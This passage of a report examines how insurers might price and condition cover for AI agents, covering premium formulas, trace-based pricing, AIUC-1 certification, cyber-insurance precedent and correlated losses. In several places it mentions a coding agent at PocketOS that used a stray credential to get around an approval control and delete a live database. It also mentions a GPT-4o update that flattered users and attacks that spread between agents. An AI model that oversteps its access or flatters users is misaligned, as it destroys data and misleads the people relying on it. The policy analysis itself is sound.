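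A better measure would combine the last two rows of the table, counting only actions that are hard to undo and weighting them by how much they could destroy. Suppose each invented firm's agent takes 2,000 such actions a year. The premium would then be $12.50 per action without the control and $5 with it. A firm whose agent took only 200 such actions, with the same amount at stake in each, would pay $2,500 without the control. This pricing would also give firms a reason to use agents less for dangerous work.

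### Tests in place of past claims

At an industry panel covered by The Royal Gazette, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said insurers can either study lawsuits to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are, or connect to a client's AI systems and stress-test them. Trout and colleagues favour testing, because past losses come from models that firms may no longer use.

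Their report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is the fullest account of how such pricing might work, but many of its authors have a stake in the market. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies and insures agents. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the report.

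Trout and colleagues give this outline of a premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × loading for correlated losses) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is the chance of an incident per unit of exposure. If the margin is 20% of the premium and also has to cover expenses, $8,000 of expected claims leads to a premium of $10,000.

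An insurer can estimate how severe an agent's mistakes could be from what similar mistakes by people have cost. It can also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent do harm, to find the worst harm it is likely to do. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of failure with performance tests, which measure how often the agent fails in the conditions it will normally face.

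Testing an agent under ordinary conditions will rarely reveal a large loss. If an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 million loss, that is about one loss per million tasks. Testers therefore have to create a dangerous situation and see how the agent responds. Suppose an agent comes across a stray credential, as the one at PocketOS did, in one year out of five, and misuses the credential in 10 of 200 test runs. The yearly chance of a loss is then a fifth of 5%, or 1%. But 10 in 200 is consistent with a true misuse rate of about 3% to 9%, so the right premium could be about $14,000 to $45,000. With 2,000 runs and the same failure rate, the premium range narrows to about $21,000 to $30,000. Testing can't show how often agents come across stray credentials, so that has to be estimated from records of real use.

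Model developers hold many of those records. Trout and colleagues want them to tell insurers which model version a policyholder runs, which tools its agent calls, how often it moves money or changes outside systems, and whether its approval steps are working. Cloud companies already give cyber insurers similar information about their customers' security settings. But policyholders may refuse. Proeve says they worry that an insurer will use internal data against them in a dispute over cover. Insurers also have a reason not to examine the data, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may itself face a claim.

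An insurer can also adjust the price to reflect features of the system without knowing exactly how much each one affects the risk. Property insurers do this when they charge less in towns where the fire service scores well on a standard scale. Trout and colleagues propose a similar score for agents. Under their proposal, a defence that separates an agent's instructions from the text it reads would earn a larger discount than a filter that only tries to spot malicious text, because a clever attacker can get past the filter.

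A discount gives a firm a financial reason to adopt a safety control only if it saves more than the control costs. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. For a hypothetical firm paying a $25,000 premium, a 25% discount would save $6,250, less than the $8,000 cost of the control, while a 40% discount would save $10,000. The control warrants a 60% discount in this example, but a cautious insurer with little evidence might offer much less.

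AIUC already sells cover on this principle. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents passing its audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes. Proeve objects that evidence is not independent when the same company tests and insures an agent. A company that pays the claims has a reason to test honestly, but a developer or a rival insurer may not trust the result.

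### Pricing one task at a time

Xu and colleagues have developed the most detailed pricing method so far. Their insured unit is an episode, which combines one customer, one task and one trace (the record of every action the agent took). They argue that an insurer should not price the model itself, because the same model may be harmless to an analyst who uses it only to read files but ruinous to a firm that uses it to move money.

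The method sorts the actions in a trace into types such as reading, writing, sending messages, moving money and deleting. It then scores each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how easily an investigator could blame the agent for the result. The first of these scores multiplies all the others, and is zero for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an email and 1 for permanently deleting something. A formula combines the action scores, giving extra weight to the highest scores, and converts the total into a chance of a claim.

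The expected claim is then:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, v is the score for how clearly the trace ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of each loss the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the limit, and E is the average over possible loss sizes. For an invented firm with the control, a $50,000 deductible, v at 1 and ρ at 0, the formula gives 0.4% of $1.95 million, or $7,800, as before.

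In one worked example, a coding agent repairs some software and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten steps alter nothing, and nearly all the risk comes from changing the live data. The method estimates a 22% chance of failure and an expected loss of $6,453, and sets a premium of $12,324 for this task. The 22% comes from the scoring formula rather than from observed failures.

Nearly half of that premium is a charge for bad outcomes, set at 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The same charge would add $48,000 to the premium of an invented firm with the control, although the firm's share of the insurer's reserve costs only $800. Xu and colleagues in effect charge each policy as if it were the insurer's only one, but an insurer with a thousand unrelated policies needs far less for each. Their simulated insurer had no reserves or reinsurance, so it had to pay every claim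 out of premiums. Even when they raised the charge to 100% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, premiums fell short in about a fifth of the simulations.

### What the results are worth

Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated portfolios in five runs of 5,000 episodes each. A single price for everyone differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

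The test favoured the method because the simulation gave each episode a hidden chance of failure and then generated the trace from it, so the traces were bound to be informative. Real traces were much less informative. When Xu and colleagues scored 5,000 real coding sessions, the score ranked a failed session as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A failed coding task is also not the same as an insured loss.

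An expert then reviewed the labels that the rules had given to 300 real traces. The expert accepted 295 unchanged, but fully accepted the reasoning behind the estimated loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. The expert was also checking suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely than if someone had labeled the traces from scratch.

Another experiment used 1,000 real coding traces to compare ways of choosing which episodes a person should review. Xu and colleagues' rule sent an episode for review whenever the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of the reviewer's time. It cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069, while sending 18.8% of episodes for review. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database command and payment sent more episodes for review (25.7%) and left that average loss higher, at $5,018. Accurate pricing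 without review did not reduce losses.

That comparison suggests the approval control could cost less if people reviewed only the riskiest actions. But nobody stopped a real loss in the experiment, and Xu and colleagues calculated the savings from assumptions about how much harm a review prevents.

The same limitation applies to all their dollar figures, because the loss labels come from their own rules, not from claims an insurer has paid. They checked the scale of the losses against 31 public cases, ranging from an $812 award over Air Canada's chatbot to a cyberattack that cost a health payments company $2.3 billion. They say their results can be used to rank pricing methods but should not be used as actual insurance rates.

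Their main theorem concerns which agents an insurer can price this way. It says that, with high probability, using traces improves on a single price by at least:

Δ − K × √((d log n + log(1/δ)) ÷ n)

Δ is the improvement that perfect knowledge of the traces would bring, n is the number of past episodes, and d is the number of features needed to describe a trace. K is a constant, and δ is the accepted chance that the result fails. The subtracted term is the error from learning on limited data. It shrinks with more episodes and grows with more features, so an agent that can do twice as many kinds of things needs roughly twice as much history for the same error.

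Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers should price only agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable past traces. They include coding and translation agents but exclude agents that set their own goals. The theorem offers no guarantee for agents without a defined role, though it doesn't prove that pricing them is impossible. It also assumes that episodes are independent, which is doubtful when many customers share a model.

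An agent's role has to limit what it is able to do as well as what it is assigned to do, as the stray token at PocketOS showed. If insurance were compulsory for agents with broad roles but insurers would price cover only for narrow ones, deployers would have to cut their agents' permissions to get cover. That could prevent some losses before any insurer had set an accurate price.

### What insurers charge now

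Few firms have bought separate AI liability cover, and Proeve calls the total premium "immaterial". One seller, Armilla, covers agents' mistakes with limits of up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model, so a $2 million policy is at least available.

Few prices have been published. The website AgentInsured estimates that a $5 million AI liability policy costs $15,000 to $45,000 a year in 2026. This is weak evidence, because the site is anonymous, presents the figure as a market observation, and says elsewhere that no standard schedule of rates exists. For comparison, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives typical rates for cyber insurance and for technology errors-and-omissions cover, which pays claims over faulty technology products and services.

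| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Cost of a $2 million limit at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| AI liability, from the anonymous website | 0.3% to 0.9% | $6,000 to $18,000 |
| Invented firm with the control | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| Invented firm without the control | 1.25% | $25,000 |

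Both invented premiums are plausible because they fall within the range for technology cover, but they are not estimates of the real risk. Real policies may also be cheaper because they exclude some losses that a mandate would cover.

Catastrophe cover for the developers of the most advanced models would cost far more. Trout expects premiums of about 6% to 10% of the limit, based on conversations with insurers. He treats anything above 10% as close to a refusal to insure.

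### Agents that change during the policy

Most liability policies last a year, but a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times in that period. Suppose an update halfway through the year raises a firm's yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 0.4% to 1%. The chance for the whole year averages 0.7%, so the insurer should expect $14,000 in claims from a firm that paid a $10,000 premium. Across a thousand such firms, the update would add $6 million to expected claims.

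A more capable model is not necessarily safer to insure. Trout and colleagues find that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and firms may trust a more capable agent with more dangerous work. Human approval may also become a less effective control. According to Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, the insurance broker Lockton has warned that human safeguards become less effective as agents make transactions faster, and that this could change how insurers price cover. An insurer that gives a discount for human approval gets little reduction in risk if staff face hundreds of requests an hour and approve them all.

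Xu and colleagues recommend that policies state whether cover continues under a new model version, and that a major upgrade lead to a new assessment or a different premium. If insurance were compulsory and cover stopped with each upgrade, a developer could leave thousands of deployers uninsured overnight and in breach of the law, even though they hadn't chosen to upgrade. The law could require the old cover to continue while the insurer tests the new version. The insurer would bear the extra risk for a few weeks, but could reduce it by testing new versions before developers release them.

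### Whether test results predict claims

Early access to a model is not guaranteed. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re pointed out that the restriction also kept Mythos away from people reinsurers rely on to evaluate it.

Gallagher Re's criticism also applies to models that anyone can test. The broker considers current evaluation methods unfit for insurance, Global Reinsurance reports, because most score a model's ability on fixed tasks and don't fully capture how it behaves in less controlled conditions. Trout and colleagues largely agree about general benchmarks, which they consider more useful for sorting applicants than for pricing cover for a particular agent. They have more confidence in tests designed around the customer's own system.

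Such tests are more relevant, but insurers still have to show that agents that do badly in them later cause more or larger losses. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of this. Since 2018, Munich Re has avoided part of the problem by selling policies that pay out when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so it needs to predict only the measured accuracy. These policies would not meet a mandate meant to compensate victims, because they pay out for a drop in accuracy rather than for a client's loss.

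An insurer using only its own claims records would need years to confirm that the approval control works. If half the thousand firms use the control and it cuts their annual risk of a loss from 1% to 0.4%, the insurer would expect about five losses a year among firms without it and two among firms with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. It would need about six years of claims for a good chance of a clear answer, and by then the agents would be different. Pooling claims from several insurers would help. Recording small mistakes and blocked actions, which are far more common than $2 million losses, would also help if they turn out to have the same causes.

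### When the riskiest firms are keenest to buy

If an insurer can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones, it has to charge them the same, and the dangerous ones get the better deal. The insurer then attracts customers who are riskier than average, raises its price to cover their claims, and drives away more of the safe firms. Economists call this adverse selection.

This matters most among firms rich enough to pay for their own mistakes, since the thousand poorer firms have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. Suppose half of a group of richer firms use the control, and each firm would pay up to $6,000 more than its expected loss to avoid an unpredictable bill. Cover is then worth $14,000 to a firm with the control and $26,000 to one without it. A single premium for the whole group would be $17,500, so the firms with the control would refuse. The insurer would then have to charge the remaining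 firms $25,000. The safer firms would go uninsured, although they would have paid the $10,000 their own cover should cost.

In Xu and colleagues' simulation, low-risk customers also left when everyone was charged the same price. Financial firms made up a growing share of those who remained, and the premium rose towards the cost of insuring them.

Under a mandate, safe firms can leave the insurance market only by giving up their agents. If half of the thousand firms used the control, the single premium would stay at $17,500 and every client would have cover. But the safer firms would pay $7,500 too much and, as under any flat premium, would save money by dropping the control. Once they all had, the premium would be $25,000 for everyone. Firms would also give up some useful agents. For example, a firm might have an agent that earns $15,000 a year and, because it has few permissions, is as safe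 as one with the control. At a premium of $17,500, the firm would stop using it.

Competition could correct this if insurers can identify the safer firms cheaply. An insurer that spent $1,000 testing each applicant could attract firms with the control by offering them a premium of $11,000. Insurers that didn't test would be left with the riskier firms and would have to charge $25,000. Most of those firms would then adopt the $8,000 control, because it would save them $14,000 in premium. Trout notes that a mandate also gives insurers more reason to invest in preventing losses, because it creates a larger pool of customers.

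Competition may also push premiums too low. Trout expects insurers to cut prices to win customers and collect data in a new market. He thinks financially weak insurers might make this worse if the law doesn't require insurers to have a strong financial rating, though he doubts the effect would be large. Low premiums would limit the discount an insurer could offer for safety controls. A firm that paid only $6,000 for its policy could never save enough on the premium to justify an $8,000 control, even if its insurer knew exactly how well the control worked.

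## Setting conditions of cover and checking that they are met

A deployer offered a premium discount can still go without the safeguard, so an insurer that considers it essential can refuse to cover any agent without it. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune that insurers can often make customers take certain steps before they are certified. For the thousand invented firms, the obvious condition is the $8,000 approval control, but an insurer would probably require other safeguards too, because the control stops only six losses in ten.

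### Five conditions and how to verify them

| Condition | How an insurer could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the access its task needs | Search the files it can read and try out each credential | Access that someone adds later |
| A person approves irreversible actions | Read the setting automatically and send harmless decoy requests | Staff who approve real requests without reading them |
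| The deployer logs commands, permissions and approvals | Ask for the full record of a few actions chosen at random | Actions that never reached the log |
| Outsiders test the agent regularly and after each model change | Choose the testers and see every result | Situations the testers did not think of |
| The deployer can stop the agent and restore lost data | Run a drill | A supplier that fails during a real incident |

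AIUC-1, the standard AIUC uses to certify agents, includes versions of these conditions. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) lists access controls and plans for AI failures among the things auditors assess. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds logs that can support an investigation. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces a mandatory requirement that outside experts check at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or reaches restricted information.

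Whether a condition would prevent a loss can depend on its wording. LatticeFlow lists two AIUC-1 controls that require alerts flagging risky outputs for timely human review, and a way for people to intervene. Neither requires the agent to wait for a human response before acting. At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds, so an alert would have come too late.

PocketOS also shows why an insurer should test permissions instead of asking about them. The company could have honestly told an insurer that its agent was working in a test copy of the system, that the stray token was for managing web domains, and that it had backups. But the token could also delete the live database, and the backups were on the same storage volume. An insurer that tried the token on a dummy volume would have discovered the first problem in minutes, and a restoration drill would have exposed the second.

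Human approval is harder to verify than a software setting, because an insurer can't directly check how carefully reviewers consider each request. If staff at one of the invented firms approved half the requests they should have refused, the control would stop three in ten losses instead of six in ten. The firm's expected claims would be $14,000 a year, but its insurer would have priced the policy for $8,000. Decoy requests, such as an order to delete a database that doesn't exist, would show how often reviewers approve dangerous actions. Many companies already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails.

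### When a deployer breaks a condition

Under an insurer-pays-first rule, an insurer would have to pay the client even if the deployer had broken a condition. It could then reclaim the money from the deployer or decline to renew the policy.

The threat of reclaiming the money does little to deter a firm with only $200,000. If we ignore the insurer's expenses, a firm that pretends to use the control expects to pay $10,000 a year, while a firm that actually uses it pays $16,000.

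Suppose the insurer makes every firm it catches cheating repay the $12,000 discount. Cheating would still be worthwhile unless the insurer caught at least six in ten cheating firms each year. If the insurer also declined to renew a cheating firm's cover, the firm could not use its agent the following year. A firm whose agent earns $30,000 would then lose the $14,000 it could have kept by being honest, so the insurer would need to catch only one cheating firm in four.

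Unannounced checks could catch firms that switch a required control off some of the time. A firm that switched it off on half of all days would have a 50% chance of passing one check on a random day, but only a 6% chance of passing all four if there were four. The threat of non-renewal depends on insurers sharing their records, as surcharges for careless drivers do.

A firm caught in February with a required control switched off could keep running the agent until its policy expired in December. The law could let the insurer cancel earlier, after a notice period during which victims stayed covered. The developer could act faster by blocking the agent's irreversible actions until the control was back on, but the insurer would need the developer's agreement.

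Conditions can also be unfair to deployers. A long policy will contain some duty that a small firm has neglected, and an insurer that wants to recover a payout from the firm has a reason to look for it. The law could limit recovery to breaches that contributed to the loss. An insurer then could not bankrupt a firm over an unrelated mistake because the firm had reviewed its incident plan late.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

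AIUC launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. The coding platform Lovable went through 51 requirements, according to Gustafsson (2026) in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*.

Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the customer's safeguards and helps close them. It then attacks the agent with hostile instructions and checks for leaked data, unsafe commands and invented facts. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba, another auditing firm, says auditors must examine production code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical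 tests every quarter.

Certificate holders include the audit software company Fieldguide (2026) and the accounting platform BlackLine. BlackLine was certified in November 2026, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). KPMG had one of its agents certified in August after more than 900 tests, and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders (KPMG, 2026).

KPMG did not publish the results of those tests. Even if all 900 had checked for the same fault and the agent had passed every one, it could still fail as often as once in 300 similar attempts. The tests covered several kinds of fault, so even with no failures, the rate for any one kind could be higher than that.

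Cursor is the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* (Moras) describes a review that combined an audit of the company's controls with hostile testing of the product. Lovable called itself the first certified coding platform on 22 July 2026, and KPMG listed Cursor on 27 August. Cursor therefore probably received its certificate between those dates, at least three months after the deletion, so the PocketOS loss was not a failure of the certificate.

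But it does show that an insurer can learn little about a deployer from a product's certificate. Cursor's auditors could not have known that a customer had left a powerful token in an unrelated file. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. He advises buyers to check whether the audit covered the version and tools they will use, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An insurer could accept Cursor's certificate as evidence about the product, but it would still have to check each deployer's permissions.

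### When the tester also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security specialist Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more companies pass, and it helps companies prepare for the tests it runs. The companies also choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business.

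Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

Their loss would depend on who pays the claims. If a partner insurer paid them and AIUC received a tenth of the profit, a $2 million claim would cost the partner about $1.8 million and AIUC $200,000. AIUC would still have a reason to test honestly, but a much weaker one than if it paid the whole claim.

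Testing by insurers is still better than certification by private bodies that AI developers usually choose and pay themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals for governments to license such bodies, which would have none of their own money at risk. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five of them. The institute prefers mandatory insurance because a bad assessment would cost the insurer its own capital.

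A separate organisation could also run the standard. US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, and Trout and colleagues recommend similar advisory bodies for agents, which would maintain standards and accredit auditors. AIUC took a step towards outside involvement in October 2026, when it announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

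There appears to be no public evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses than others. Comparing the losses of the two groups would not show whether certification reduces them, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification, just as careful drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring. AIUC could produce better evidence by publishing how often agents fail the same tests before and after it closes their gaps, and later whether the agents with the worst scores have more claims. Until then, a legislature would have little basis for making this certificate, or any other, a condition of compulsory cover.

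### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring agents because it also covers software that changes quickly, and its insurers have to judge safeguards they can't easily see. The market began to grow after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Customers sued, and companies wanted cover for the cost.

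In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, reward companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, faster than a government could change its rules. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this did not happen, and that insurers paid for the damage but did little to prevent it.

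They give several reasons:

- Companies kept many incidents secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the insurers, who responded with large price increases.
- Insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while some of its old accounts didn't have it.
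- Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company had little to gain from better security. (The discounts of up to 25% that some insurers give for excellent security may be too small to pay for the safeguards.)

Insurers also learned less than they could have from the incidents they did hear about. Schwarcz and Wolff note that an insurer may avoid collecting details because people suing its policyholder could obtain them. Their earlier study with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation after a breach to keep its findings confidential. Some tell investigators not to put conclusions in writing, or refuse to share them with the insurer. This can protect the company in court, but the insurer then can't tell which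 safeguard failed. The interviews are good evidence that the practice exists and of the reasons for it, but they can't establish how many later breaches it caused.

The same thing could easily happen with agents. A deployer's lawyer would not want a written report explaining that staff had approved the deletion without reading the request. An insurer-pays-first scheme would partly solve this, because a victim who is paid without a dispute has less need of the report. The law could also bar claimants from using the report against the deployer, provided that victims kept access to the agent's logs.

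Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favorable to cyber insurers, crediting their caution in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require it. But companies had other reasons to adopt it, including pressure from customers and regulators, so it is uncertain how much insurers contributed.

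US cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, also fell from about two-thirds in 2021 to under half in 2022, after many of them had tightened their security requirements. The fall is consistent with the requirements having worked, but premiums had also risen sharply. If premiums rise by half and claims stay the same, a loss ratio of 66% falls to 44%. A better measure would be the number of claims per insured company, adjusted for changes in how often criminals attack. Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would not be enough, since insurers turn away applicants with poor security.

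Schwarcz and Wolff's own case has a similar weakness. They show that insurers did not do what officials had hoped, but they have no measure of how secure the same companies would have been without insurance. Their account of the questionnaires and pricing is convincing, and it supports the narrower conclusion that cyber insurers gave companies a weak incentive to improve their security.

### Whether agents will be harder to insure

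Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do worse with AI because companies have strong reasons to hide its failures, the technology changes quickly, and even its developers disagree about how to make it safe. They cite an Accenture survey in which only 20% of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks.

They also cite an IBM study from 2025, which seems to suggest the opposite. Of the companies it surveyed, 13% had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. If that is right, many companies lacked a basic safeguard that an insurer could demand without first answering a difficult research question. The 97% figure would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of unbreached companies that lacked access controls.

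Agents may be easier to insure than computer networks because many of their losses are accidents, while most cyber losses involve an attacker who adapts to new defences. An agent that deletes data by mistake isn't trying to get around the approval control, though it may still get around it to complete its task, as the PocketOS agent did when it looked for another credential. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents could in theory be easier to predict, but they think AI is developing too fast for that to help outside narrow uses.

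An insurer can also test an agent many times in a copy of the deployer's system, which it could never do with a company's staff. Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers competing for customers in a growing market won't pay for such testing. Automated checks would be cheap enough if shared across a thousand similar firms, but an insurance mandate alone would not make insurers build them.

Schwarcz and Wolff also worry that AI losses are spread over many types of policy, so no group of insurers will specialise in them. A mandate could solve that by requiring a dedicated policy.

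### Insurers as regulators

The argument over cyber insurance is part of an older one about whether insurers can act as regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) compared the two because both estimate harms and decide which safety measures are worthwhile. Supporters of this view point to insurers that wrote safety codes, audited their customers, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that insurers often do none of this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises sceptics' examples of insurers cutting prices to win customers, failing to cooperate, and even encouraging policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

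Nobody in the debate denies that insurance sometimes reduces harm. Trout says the open questions are how often, how strongly and under what conditions. The cases described so far suggest that one condition is that insurers can check the relevant facts without relying on the customer's word. Michigan's insurers could find out how old a fuel tank was, and crash tests gave motor insurers results that manufacturers could not dispute. Cyber insurers had only their customers' answers to a form. For AI agents, an approval setting is easier to check than how carefully staff read the requests.

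Insurers can also restrict a technology without making it safer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that US insurers now regulate AI mainly by excluding it from their policies, instead of setting standards that a business could meet to get cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should set rules directly, starting with compulsory incident reports, audits and tests. This is compatible with an insurance mandate, because a law that requires deployers to insure could also require insurers to test agents and report what they find. The history of cyber insurance is a reason to introduce both requirements at once. The United States did not pass its law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the officials' meeting with experts.

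### Signs of a failing scheme

A supervisor could find out before a disaster whether insurers were doing their job. One bad sign would be insurers relying on questionnaires instead of tests. The supervisor could ask each insurer how many of its policies it had tested in the past year by trying a credential, reading an approval setting or sending a decoy request. Insurers may already be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap is only suggestive.

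Another warning sign would be conditions that never change. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, but frequent revision proves little by itself because some changes only clarify the wording. An insurer should be able to name a condition it added or dropped because of a claim or a failed test.

It can do that only if it analyses its claims. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggested classifying AI incidents by the source of the failure, the control that prevented or limited the loss, and the result of any correction. An insurer that records only the date and the amount paid cannot classify incidents this way. If all thousand invented firms used the approval control, their insurer would have about four losses a year to study. It should find out whether a person approved the damaging command in each case. If a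 person approved all four, the insurer should stop relying on approval alone and add another condition, such as a daily limit on payments.

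## Preparing for losses that strike many policyholders at once

So far, the losses at the thousand hypothetical firms have been unrelated, and an insurer can plan for about four of those a year. But the firms all run the same kind of agent, so one fault in its model could cause hundreds of losses in a week, a danger insurers call accumulation risk.

### What one shared fault would cost

Pooling works because unrelated losses spread fairly evenly over a large group. If all thousand firms use the approval control, their combined losses average $8 million a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical year differs from the average) of about $4 million. With 100,000 such firms, the average would be a hundred times larger but the standard deviation only ten times larger, so the standard deviation per firm would fall from about $4,000 to $400.

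If there is also a 1% chance each year that a fault in the shared model hits a fifth of the firms, the average loss rises by only $4 million a year. But the losses in the year it happens are $400 million, and the insurer must have that money available. If investors want a 10% return on it and safe bonds pay 2%, holding it costs the insurer 8% a year. This adds $32,000 to the annual cost of each policy, four times what the insurer expects to pay for a firm's unrelated losses.

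The premium before expenses would rise from about $8,000 to $44,000. A firm whose agent earns $30,000 a year would stop using the agent, even though the control and all the expected harm together come to only $20,000.

Selling more policies would not solve this. Xu and colleagues show why with a simple model, in which a firm's claims Y come from one of two sources:

Y = (1 − Z) × Y(ordinary) + Z × Y(shared)

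Z equals 1 in a year with a shared failure, which has probability q, and 0 in any other year. As the number of firms grows, the variance of the average claim (the square of its standard deviation) approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (E[Y(shared)] − E[Y(ordinary)])²

E stands for the average, and the result does not depend on the number of firms. In the example, q is 1% and the average claim is $400,000 higher in a year with a shared fault, so the standard deviation is at least about $40,000 per firm.

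### Where shared losses could come from

According to Trout and colleagues, three developers are behind most deployments: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A change at any of them can reach thousands of businesses at once. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Retiring a model can also change the risk at many firms on the same day.

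Trout and colleagues point out that developers offer several families of models, and that most companies building agents keep a backup model from another developer. A backup helps most when a model goes offline, and less when the model keeps working but makes mistakes that look plausible, because nobody knows to switch.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a faulty AI model with a hurricane, which has a name, a date and a measurable strength. The model's failure has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. An insurer might receive dozens of claims before realising that they had the same cause.

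Shared losses could start elsewhere too:

- **Common suppliers.** Trout and colleagues estimate that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.
- **Attacks that work on many models.** Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents to other software. None had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote, partly because developers fix such flaws quickly.
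- **Agents that deal with each other.** An error can pass from one organisation's agent to another's without either organisation seeing the whole path, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns.
- **The law.** One appeal ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for losses that their insurers had not priced. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

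The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited. Trout and colleagues think the risk is low or manageable for now but expect it to grow quickly. The 1% in the example is therefore only an illustration, and a real insurer would have little data for estimating the actual figure.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

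An insurer could reduce the danger by spreading its policies across developers. Suppose the thousand firms were split equally among four models, each with its own 1% yearly chance of a fault that hits a fifth of its users. The average loss would stay the same, but one fault would cost $100 million instead of $400 million. Two faults would occur in the same year only about once in 1,700 years. The insurer could hold $100 million and charge each firm $8,000 for holding it, which would save each firm $24,000.

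The saving depends on the models failing separately, but experiments suggest they often fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

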